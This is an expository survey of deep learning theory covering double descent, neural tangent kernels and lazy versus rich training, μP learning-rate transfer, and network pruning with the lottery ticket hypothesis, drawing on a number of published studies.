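An account of the peak in a neural network should say what the network does differently on either side of it. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, did this for a network small enough to draw. Each input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active at a time. The network had to squeeze the input into two numbers and reconstruct it from them:

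$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that such networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

Since $h$ consists of two numbers, it can be plotted as a point in the plane. When the training set was small, the training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction, while the individual features lay in no visible order. When the training set was large, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. It now stored features, which also occur in new inputs, instead of individual examples. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was messy and test loss had a clear bump. The researchers had added no noise to the data. They attribute the bump to the unavoidable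 loss of information when 10,000 features pass through two numbers, so missing information again acts as noise.

Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, repeated the work and found the same pattern. Some of Jermyn's numbers were very different, for reasons nobody could identify. His networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and test loss peaked at 5,000 instead of about 1.01.

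Jermyn also tested two explanations for when the change happens. Stronger weight decay had no visible effect on the timing, which counts against the idea that the change comes when the weights can no longer grow large enough to keep the examples apart. The change did come later for rarer features, as expected if the network needs to see each feature several times in different combinations. The networks began to store features once each one had appeared about ten times in the training set, although the results fit this pattern less closely with more than two hidden dimensions. Henighan and colleagues call their account naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

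### Noisy labels inside a larger network

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, January 2026) examines the internals of more ordinary networks as they go through double descent during training. The researchers trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images.

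For about the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correct labels, which matches what Arpit and colleagues had seen. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. After that, test loss fell again while the network continued to fit the wrong labels. The two smaller networks, trained for up to a million epochs, ended up fitting both kinds of label about as well as the large one, but their test loss never fell a second time. Fitting everything is therefore not enough for benign overfitting in networks, just as it is not enough in linear regression.

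Kubo and colleagues then compared the average activations for, say, frog images labelled "frog" with those for frog images labelled as something else. The two averages moved apart during training, most of all in the layers near the output. Test images of frogs that the network classified correctly produced activations close to those of the correctly labelled frogs. The network seems to process mislabelled images along a separate route, which limits their effect on new images. This resembles storing noise in weak directions.

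The separation can't be the full explanation, because it was about as strong in the five-layer network, which had no second descent. In the seven-layer network, it also began at around 1,000 epochs, when test loss was still rising. Kubo and colleagues review another explanation, that a network learns different parts of the task at different speeds. The test error for each part falls and then rises, and the sum of these errors can fall twice. They think this does not explain why the network predicts so well after it has fitted the wrong labels.

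### Language models and repeated data

As with growing language models, studies of vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images, generally show no peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as reasons. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) cites work proposing that double descent may not be an inherent property of deep learning.

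A simpler reason is the amount of data. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, test loss peaked when the training text roughly filled the model's capacity. Current language models train on far more text than that, so making one several times larger doesn't bring it to that point.

Repeating the training data could produce a peak in test error, because each further pass raises effective model complexity while the number of distinct examples stays the same. The image experiments were extreme cases. The ResNets trained on each picture 4,000 times, and the seven-layer network of Kubo and colleagues trained on each one 100,000 times. With noisy labels, test error in the largest networks rose and then fell again, while networks that could only just fit the data got worse the longer they trained. A language model that makes many passes over a small collection of text might therefore show a peak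 that it would avoid in a single pass, though this extrapolates from much smaller networks and different tasks.

Repeating only some of the examples has a different effect. Jermyn tried this in the two-dimensional toy model and found that two or three copies of an example made little difference. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network represented it with its own direction alongside those of four features, and the fifth feature no longer had one.

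## Why does a very wide network train like a linear model, and where does that description fail?

In the linear regressions that explain double descent, the squared error is convex in the weights, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the minimum from any starting point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck far above zero. Yet standard image networks fitted even random labels almost perfectly. Theorists had to explain why training finds a perfect fit at all before asking which of the many it finds.

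Simon Du and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* and *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (both 2018) that gradient descent reaches zero training loss when a network is wide enough. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach point out in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that in results of this kind the loss falls exponentially fast while the weights hardly move. Over such a short distance, the network's output is almost linear in its weights, and the squared error of a linear model is convex.

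### Deriving the neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, turned this idea into a description of the whole course of training. Take a network with one output, $f(x;\theta)$, and starting weights $\theta_0$. Expanding the output around the starting weights and keeping only the first-order term gives

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

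The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$ but can be a complicated function of $x$. It is a linear regression whose features are the entries of the gradient at initialisation, one for each parameter.

Now train the network on $n$ examples with the loss $\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, using steps so small that training is effectively continuous. The weights change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

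By the chain rule, the prediction at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$, so

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much a change in the weights that raises the output at $x'$ also raises the output at $x$. The equation is exact for any network, but $K$ normally changes as the weights change. In the linear approximation, $K$ keeps its starting value, which makes the equation solvable.

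Let $\mathbf K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training examples and $e$ the list of training errors. Then $de/dt=-\mathbf K e$. The matrix has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues $\lambda_k\ge 0$. The part of the error along the $k$-th eigenvector follows

$$e_k(t)=e_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

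Each part of the error shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero, and the smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width all the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs of equal length, if the network has a hidden layer and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial.

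### Two similar inputs

Suppose two training examples have $K(x_1,x_1)=K(x_2,x_2)=1$ and $K(x_1,x_2)=0.9$. Their labels are 1.0 and 0.6, and the network starts by predicting 0 for both. The eigenvectors of $\mathbf K$ are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.1. The average of the labels, 0.8, determines their component along the first eigenvector, and the difference between them, 0.4, determines their component along the second.

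| Training time | Share of average learned | Share of difference learned | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 0.70 and 0.66 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 0.93 and 0.67 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 0.99 and 0.61 |

The network soon learns that both labels are around 0.8, but takes much longer to learn that they differ. If the labels had been 1 and −1, as they might be if assigned at random, the whole error would lie in the slow direction, and the network would have removed only 10% of it after one unit of time. For networks that train like linear models, this predicts the order that Arpit and colleagues observed, with patterns shared by similar inputs learned before noise. Jacot and colleagues saw it as a theoretical reason for stopping training early.

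The kernel also determines the prediction for a new input. If the network starts from zero predictions and trains to the end, the result is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}K(x,x_i)\,(\mathbf K^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j .$$

For a new input whose kernel value with each example is 0.95, this formula gives each label a weight of one half, so the prediction is 0.8.

### Why the kernel stays fixed in a wide network

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why width matters. Let

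$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and all the starting weights are random and of size about 1. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the output at a moderate size, because $m$ random terms that partly cancel add up to about $\sqrt m$.

In a network of width $m$, changing one weight by 1 changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 when $m=10{,}000$. Changing each of the 10,000 output weights by just 0.01 can therefore change the output by 1, since $10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1$. Such small changes leave the gradients, and therefore the kernel, almost unchanged. The kernel also depends less on the random starting weights as the network gets wider, because it is an average over many independent units.

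Jacot and colleagues proved both statements for fully connected networks of any depth, in the limit where all hidden layers become infinitely wide. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights, so the training labels do not affect it.

The formula for the limiting kernel has one term for learning in the last layer and another for learning in all the layers before it. Each hidden unit changes very little, but together these changes affect the output substantially. This contradicts the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, which describes this limit as one in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

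In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues at Google Brain compared networks of practical size with their linearised versions. The two sets of predictions agreed closely across several architectures, training methods and loss functions.

### Lazy and rich training

Chizat and colleagues showed that width is only one way to get this behaviour, which they called lazy training and traced to the scale of the output. The single-weight model $f(w)=\alpha(w^2-1)$ illustrates this when it starts at $w=1$, where the output is 0, and is trained towards a target of 3.

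- With $\alpha=1$, the weight has to reach 2. The kernel, which is the squared slope, grows from 4 to 16, so the linear approximation is poor.
- With $\alpha=100$, the weight only has to reach 1.015. The kernel grows by 3%, and the model trains almost like a straight line.

In general, training is lazy when the quantity

$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $f_0-y$ is the initial error, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the example $\kappa$ is 1.5 for the small scale and 0.015 for the large one. Almost any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and someone multiplies it by a large enough number.

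For a network with one hidden layer whose output is $\alpha(m)$ times a sum over $m$ units, the formula gives an expected $\kappa$ of at most order $m^{-1/2}+1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. With the usual factor $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms go to zero as $m$ grows, and the network becomes lazy. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays constant, so a very wide network can still change its internal features. Researchers use the term "rich" for training in which features change substantially.

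Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows the difference. A "teacher" network with three hidden units labels two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" with 200 hidden units learns to match it. Each hidden unit has two input weights, so one can plot it as a point in the plane. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered along the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell.

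In the original study, Chizat and colleagues also measured the effect on new data. They trained students with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. As they made the starting weights larger, which has the same effect as a larger multiplier, test loss rose and then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. When they widened the student instead, it generalised poorly with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, but its test loss stayed close to zero with $1/m$.

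### Predictions from a fixed kernel

For networks that do train lazily, theorists can use the kernel to answer questions that most theories of deep learning can't. Simon and colleagues report that it accurately predicts the average test error of linearised networks for any target function. The calculation uses the kernel's eigenvalues over the data distribution and the share of the target that lies along each eigenvector. A network needs few examples to learn the parts of the target with large eigenvalues and many to learn the rest. Because the architecture determines the kernel, the calculation also shows which functions a given architecture learns easily. Unlike compressibility bounds, this method estimates the error itself and doesn't require a trained network.

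The formula for the final prediction also helps with data attribution, working out how much each training example contributed to a prediction. In the two-example case, each example had a weight of one half, so raising the first label by 0.2 would raise the new prediction by 0.1.

### How far real networks depart from it

These successes concern the linearised model, and several groups measured how much worse it is than the network it approximates. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, first normally and then with an output multiplier of ten million:

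| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did worse than simpler linear methods that learn no features, which had reached 82% to 84%. They also failed to fit their training images, because many eigenvalues were so small that training along the corresponding directions would have taken far too long. The gap between the linearised and ordinary networks therefore overstates the value of learning features. Chizat and colleagues mention another linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, that had a test accuracy of 77.4%.

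Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, asked when during training the fixed kernel stops being a good description. They trained ResNet20, a small image network, normally for some number of epochs, then computed the kernel and continued with linearised training from that point. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after three or four epochs of normal training, the linearised model's final error was a third or less of its error with the initial kernel. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised model did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200.

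A high learning rate was only part of the reason for the difference. After some normal training, Fort and colleagues switched to either linearised training or normal training at a very low learning rate. Normal training still gave better results when they switched during the first few epochs, but the two were about equally good when they switched later. The kernel therefore describes training at a low learning rate much better once the network has learned useful features.

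Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models train almost linearly during fine-tuning. Linearisation may work for some fine-tuning because the model already has features from pretraining and needs only a small change in its weights to learn the new task.

### More data widens the gap

A difference of a few percentage points could depend on the dataset or on details of training. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how quickly test error falls with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of artificial but realistic images. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, with the following exponents:

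| Model | $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Kernel at infinite width | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Starting kernel of the actual network | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage under changes to the width, learning rate and training method within practical limits. The exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the base width and 0.279 at 16 times the base width. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the exponent to 0.262, still well above that of either kernel.

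Vyas and colleagues had scaled their networks so that they must become kernels at infinite width. The theory then implies that an extremely wide network should lose its advantage over the kernel. When they widened a network while keeping the number of training images fixed, test error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was stronger in a second task, where networks with up to 4,096 channels learned from 1,000 photographs whether a house number was odd or even. The theory correctly predicted that very wide networks would approach the kernel, but the kernel had a higher test error than networks of ordinary width.

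Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel changes mostly in the first few epochs. On logarithmic scales, the error of the kernel taken from the network stayed nearly constant for about half an epoch, then fell at a steady rate until the network had fitted most of its training data. They acknowledge that the measurements by Fort and colleagues are compatible with this, because a steady fall on logarithmic scales looks like a rapid drop followed by slow progress on ordinary ones. The disagreement is about whether training has two distinct phases.

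The kernel also changes with the amount of training data. A kernel taken from a network trained on $n$ images and fitted to those same images matched the network. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images improved more slowly than the network as the data grew further, with scaling exponents of only about 0.10. A theory that lets the kernel adapt once and then fixes it would therefore fail to describe how networks improve with data.

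Proofs for artificial tasks show why a fixed kernel's inability to learn features matters. Suppose inputs have 100 dimensions and the target is a cubic function of a single direction, which the learner does not know. A network that learns features can find that direction, which takes 100 numbers to specify, and then fit a curve along it. A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot concentrate on one, so it has to learn a general cubic function of 100 variables, which has 171,700 third-order coefficients.

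*Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) similarly states that, for inputs on a sphere, the NTK does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to low-dimensional structure. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the target depends on only one or a few directions.

### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

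These failures raised the question of whether a network could be infinitely wide and still learn features. In 2018, several groups had already found that networks with one hidden layer could, if the output factor was $1/m$. Each weight then has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, instead of by 0.01 as in the earlier example. The random initial output shrinks to zero as the width grows, but training can still produce whatever output is needed. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because it describes the distribution of the hidden units rather than each unit individually.

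The idea took longer to extend to deep networks, where each layer's starting size and learning rate can depend on width differently. In a framework called Tensor Programs, Greg Yang and his co-authors wrote each learning rate as $\eta_0\cdot m^c$ and asked which exponents $c$ give stable training at infinite width. They found that every stable choice that changes the network at all leads to either lazy or rich training. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the choice that makes features change as much as possible while keeping training stable.

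In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and standard starting values, the output weights are of size about $1/\sqrt m$. One step of plain gradient descent changes each output weight by an amount that doesn't depend on $m$, and the effects on the output add up over all $m$ units. Going from 100 to 10,000 units therefore makes the same learning rate change the output about 100 times as much, so engineers have to lower it. But if they lower it equally for both layers, the first layer's weights hardly change and the network becomes lazy.

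μP starts the output weights at about $1/m$. It multiplies their learning rate by $1/m$ and that of the first layer by $m$. A step then changes the hidden features and the output by amounts that don't depend on width. Other layers and training methods need different exponents.

This suggests that the best value of $\eta_0$ should be about the same for small and large models, and experiments confirmed it. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. With standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models grew. With μP it hardly changed, so engineers can find the best rate on a small model and use it for a large one, which saves many expensive training runs. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* calls this perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory.

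The theory does not fully explain why the method works so well. It shows that the best settings converge as width goes to infinity, but engineers need them to be close to their limits at widths they can train. According to Simon and colleagues, recent work suggests that a few statistics of the network determine the best settings and converge quickly. Later work extended the method to networks of different depth.

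Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, and that finite size normally reduces accuracy. Vyas and colleagues found that moderately wide networks did better than very wide ones, but this doesn't refute the belief, because their experiments used the lazy scaling, where features can change only if the width is finite. With the rich scaling, an infinitely wide network can learn features too.

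### A theory with an evolving kernel

In the rich limit, the simple exponential solution no longer applies because the kernel changes during training. Two papers from May 2026 study generalisation in networks that learn features, without taking the width to infinity. Li and Xu report that their bound is orders of magnitude tighter than bounds from infinite-width linearisation. Litman and Guo, in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the kernel throughout training.

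The analysis starts from the exact equation for $df(x)/dt$ and adds up the effect of the changing kernel over time. This divides the possible patterns of training error into those that training reduced, called the "signal channel", and those on which it had no effect at all, called the "reservoir". The first result is that error in the reservoir cannot influence any prediction on new data.

For example, if two identical photographs are labelled 1 and 0, the network can only predict the same value for both, and it settles on 0.5. The two remaining errors would move the weights in opposite directions and cancel, so they don't affect any other prediction. The general proof also uses the fact that an error that never moves the weights cannot change the network's output for any input.

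The second theorem concerns squared error. Over any stretch of training from time $s$ to time $T$, the change in the test predictions is a linear function of the change in the training predictions:

$$f_{\text{test}}(T)-f_{\text{test}}(s)=A\,\big(f_{\text{train}}(T)-f_{\text{train}}(s)\big).$$

With a fixed kernel, $A$ contains the weights of one half from the two-example case. The theorem doesn't assume that the kernel stays close to its starting value. However, $A$ depends on the path that the network's weights took, which depends on the labels. Computing $A$ requires recording the gradients at both the training and the test inputs throughout the run. The theorem therefore describes a completed run and doesn't predict the test error of a new one.

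Litman and Guo tested the formula on a network whose kernel at one point differed from its starting value by 4.8 times that value's size. The predicted changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the real changes and a relative error of 0.165. They describe the match as exact, but an error of that size makes it approximate. The theorem assumes continuous training, while real training takes finite steps, which may account for some of the error.

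A third result concerns noise that the network does fit. Because SGD picks its batches at random, each step has an average part and a random part. In a direction that reflects a real pattern, the average parts add up in proportion to the training time $T$. In a direction that reflects only noise, the average parts are smaller by a factor of about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples, and the random parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{\eta T/b}$ for learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$. With 10,000 examples, the average effect of noise would build up at about 1% of the rate of a real pattern.

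This result relies on stronger assumptions than the first two. Replacing two training examples must change the gradient in the noise direction by no more than about $1/n$. This is close to assuming that the network depends little on individual examples, which is a large part of what a theory of generalisation has to explain. The exact form of the result also requires each batch to be independent of earlier training, which fails once the network sees the same examples again.

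Litman and Guo's explanation of benign overfitting can't be right for squared error. They say that the noise sits in the reservoir when the network fits its data exactly. But training leaves error in the reservoir unchanged, so a network that has fitted every noisy label can have no noise there. The noise must be in the signal channel, in directions where fitting it changes test predictions only slightly. Bartlett and colleagues had already described this mechanism for linear regression. Litman and Guo's formula for the fixed-kernel case gives a test error that grows with the amount of noise.

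The theory also led to a new training rule. For each example in a batch, Litman and Guo ask whether a step computed from the other examples would reduce its loss. Averaged over the batch, the answer for a single weight is positive when

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the examples' gradients for that weight. Three examples with gradients 1, 1 and 1 pass the test. Gradients of 4, −1 and 0 have the same mean but fail, because most of the mean comes from one example. The rule updates only the weights that pass, and is a small addition to AdamW, a widely used training method.

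In a modular arithmetic task known for grokking, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps with the rule and 29,450 without it. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. Its accuracy on clean pairs, averaged over three runs, was 64.1% with the rule and 56.6% without it. A network that had to solve a physics equation from noisy measurements reached the target error in 1,400 iterations with the rule, compared with 3,300 for the best version of AdamW they tried.

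These gains are better evidence for the rule than for the theory behind it, because the rule can be derived by comparing the gradients within one batch, without the reservoir or the formula that links training and test predictions.

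## Why can most weights be removed after training but not before it?

The theory of double descent and of very wide networks explains why extra weights need not harm predictions, but not whether a network still needs all its weights after training. Often it doesn't need them all. Engineers could prune nine out of ten weights from several well-known image networks without losing accuracy. But the smaller networks that remained were hard to train from new random starting weights, even though good values for those weights were known to exist.

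### Choosing weights by curvature or by size

One could choose which weights to remove by setting each to zero in turn and measuring how much the training loss rises, but a large network has too many weights for this. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), estimated the rise instead. If the weights $u_i$ change by small amounts $\delta u_i$, the loss $E$ changes by

$$\delta E=\sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j+\dots,$$

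where $g_i$ are the first derivatives of the loss and $h_{ij}$ the second derivatives. After training, the network is near a minimum, so the first sum is about zero. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the cross terms and everything of higher order. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k=-u_k$, so the estimated cost of deleting it, its saliency, is

$$s_k=\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2 .$$

For example, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature $h_{kk}$ of 100 has a saliency of 0.5. A weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so it is the one to delete, even though it is larger.

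The method was tested on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. The formula predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, could be deleted with almost no change in performance on training or test data. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss considerably more than this method did, and random deletion was far worse than either.

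The prediction fails for larger numbers of deletions partly because it leaves out the cross terms. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, both equal to 1, and the loss is $\frac12(u_1+u_2-2)^2$. Each weight has a saliency of 0.5, so the predicted increase in loss from deleting both is 1, but the true increase is 2 because neither weight is left to contribute to the sum. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the Optimal Brain Surgeon method, criticised the assumption that cross terms are zero and warned that small weights can be necessary for low error.

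In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues nevertheless went back to choosing weights by size, which needs no second derivatives. They removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, retrained the rest, and repeated the cycle. This reduced AlexNet, an image network from 2012, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error on ImageNet stayed at 42.8%. A larger network, VGG-16, went from 138 million to 10.3 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell.

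Han and colleagues advised retraining the surviving weights from their trained values. Restarting the pruned layers from random values gave worse results, which they attributed to features that had adapted to one another during the original training. Pruning therefore reduced the computation needed to run a network, but not to train it. AlexNet took 75 hours to train, and retraining the pruned version took another 173 hours.

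### The lottery ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to train the sparse network alone. They kept a copy of the original random weights and went through the following steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Remove the smallest 20% of the weights that remain.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the smaller network.

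After 15 rounds, about $0.8^{15}\approx3.5\%$ of the weights remain. The procedure produces a mask $m$ with a 1 for each remaining weight and a 0 for each removed one. Applying the mask to the starting weights $\theta_0$ gives the sparse network $m\odot\theta_0$. If this network can be trained to match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps, it is called a winning ticket. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every dense network with random starting weights contains a winning ticket.

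A small fully connected network for MNIST, with 266,000 weights, trained faster as it shrank. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Its test accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's with 13.5% of the weights left, and about the same with 3.6% left. In three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the largest accuracy gains were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the network, and the tickets beat the full networks as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

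To see whether the mask alone was responsible, Frankle and Carbin gave the same sparse networks new random starting weights. The MNIST network began to lose accuracy with 21% of its weights left, while the ticket did so only at 2.9%. The starting values therefore mattered. The weights in tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so they hadn't simply started close to their final values.

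Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork, so large networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They did not test this. The existence of tickets is weak evidence for the conjecture, since they found tickets only by training the network repeatedly.

### Tickets and the learning rate

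*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether the small network was hard to train. For methods that remove whole channels of a convolutional network, training the small network from random weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning the pruned one, given comparable computation. In these cases, pruning was useful for finding a good architecture. Training from random weights still did worse when individual weights were removed on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, but at most 74.9% from random weights.

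They also found that the advantage of a ticket's original weights depended on the learning rate. After removing 80% of the weights of VGG-16 in one step, they trained it on CIFAR-10 from either its original initial weights or new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights reached 92.8% accuracy and the new ones 92.1%, but at the usual rate of 0.1 both reached 93.7%.

Frankle and Carbin had seen this dependence too, and had found that warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, could restore the tickets. They replied that a very large network can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train from random values, and that the starting weights matter only beyond that point. Later measurements by Frankle and others at more extreme sparsities show both effects:

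| Network and learning rate | Weights left | Full network | Ticket | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 with warm-up | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |

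Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, added that some winning tickets had been compared with a poorly trained full network. In the original setting for ResNet-20, with 78 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%. With 160 epochs, the full network reached 89.6% and the ticket only 87.4%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%. They proposed that a ticket should match the full network at its best settings and clearly beat both the same mask with new random weights and an ordinary small network with equally many weights. No ticket from existing methods met all these conditions, though some met a looser version.

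*Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) offers a reason why the learning rate matters. At a low rate, the trained weights remain correlated with the starting weights, so a mask chosen from the trained weights also suits the starting ones. This correlation is compatible with the finding that the weights in tickets move a long way. For example, a weight that grows from 0.1 to 0.5 has moved far, but it keeps its original sign and has a large value.

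### Rewinding and straight paths between solutions

For larger networks, the remedy was to reset the surviving weights to their values from an early training step $k$ instead of their initial values. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, called this rewinding and found a measurement that shows when it works.

They made two copies of a network at step $k$ and finished training each with its own random order of examples, which gave weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Then they measured the error $\mathcal E$ of the networks on the straight line between the two:

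$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E(W_1)+\mathcal E(W_2)\big).$$

If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst network between them has 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. When the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step $k$ if the barrier was below two percentage points.

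Of the full networks, only the small MNIST network was stable at the start of training. For the others, networks in the middle of the line did no better than guessing, although both ends were accurate. They became stable early in training, after 3% of the steps for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. From then on, the random order of examples no longer affected which low-error region the network ended up in.

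The sparsest subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. They were stable from the start only in the settings where the original procedure had worked. In the other settings, rewinding to a later step made them stable, and they reached the full network's accuracy at about the same point. This happened at epoch 5 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 for Inception-v3, long before the full networks became stable. Networks with random masks stayed unstable and inaccurate at these sparsities, except on MNIST.

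This link between stability and accuracy accounted for a set of conflicting results and made it possible to extend the procedure to ImageNet. However, it remains a correlation, and it holds only at some levels of pruning. ResNet-20 needed no special mask with more than 80% of its weights left, and with fewer than 13.4% left, none of the rewinding points tested was good enough. For VGG-16, random masks worked with at least 16.8% of the weights left, which supports Frankle and Carbin's reply about moderate pruning.

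Nagarajan and Kolter had already found straight paths of this kind between small networks trained on separate parts of MNIST. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with recognising the importance of these paths, and cites a later proof that two models not connected by such a path must use dissimilar mechanisms.

### What the mask tells an untrained network

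It is odd that the mask helps, because the procedure chooses it from weights at the end of training and applies it to weights from near the beginning. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) explained this geometrically in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in space, and a mask restricts training to the flat subspace in which the removed weights are zero. Around the current solution is a region of equally accurate points that can be reached from it in a straight line without crossing a barrier of higher error. According to Paul and colleagues, the mask is useful because its subspace intersects this region.

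They tested this by comparing solutions from successive rounds of pruning. At higher sparsities, a straight path without a barrier joined two successive solutions exactly when both matched the full network. In early rounds, setting the smallest weights to zero left the network inside the region. In later rounds it moved the network out, but retraining brought it back. In the round where accuracy fell, the network was outside the region even after retraining.

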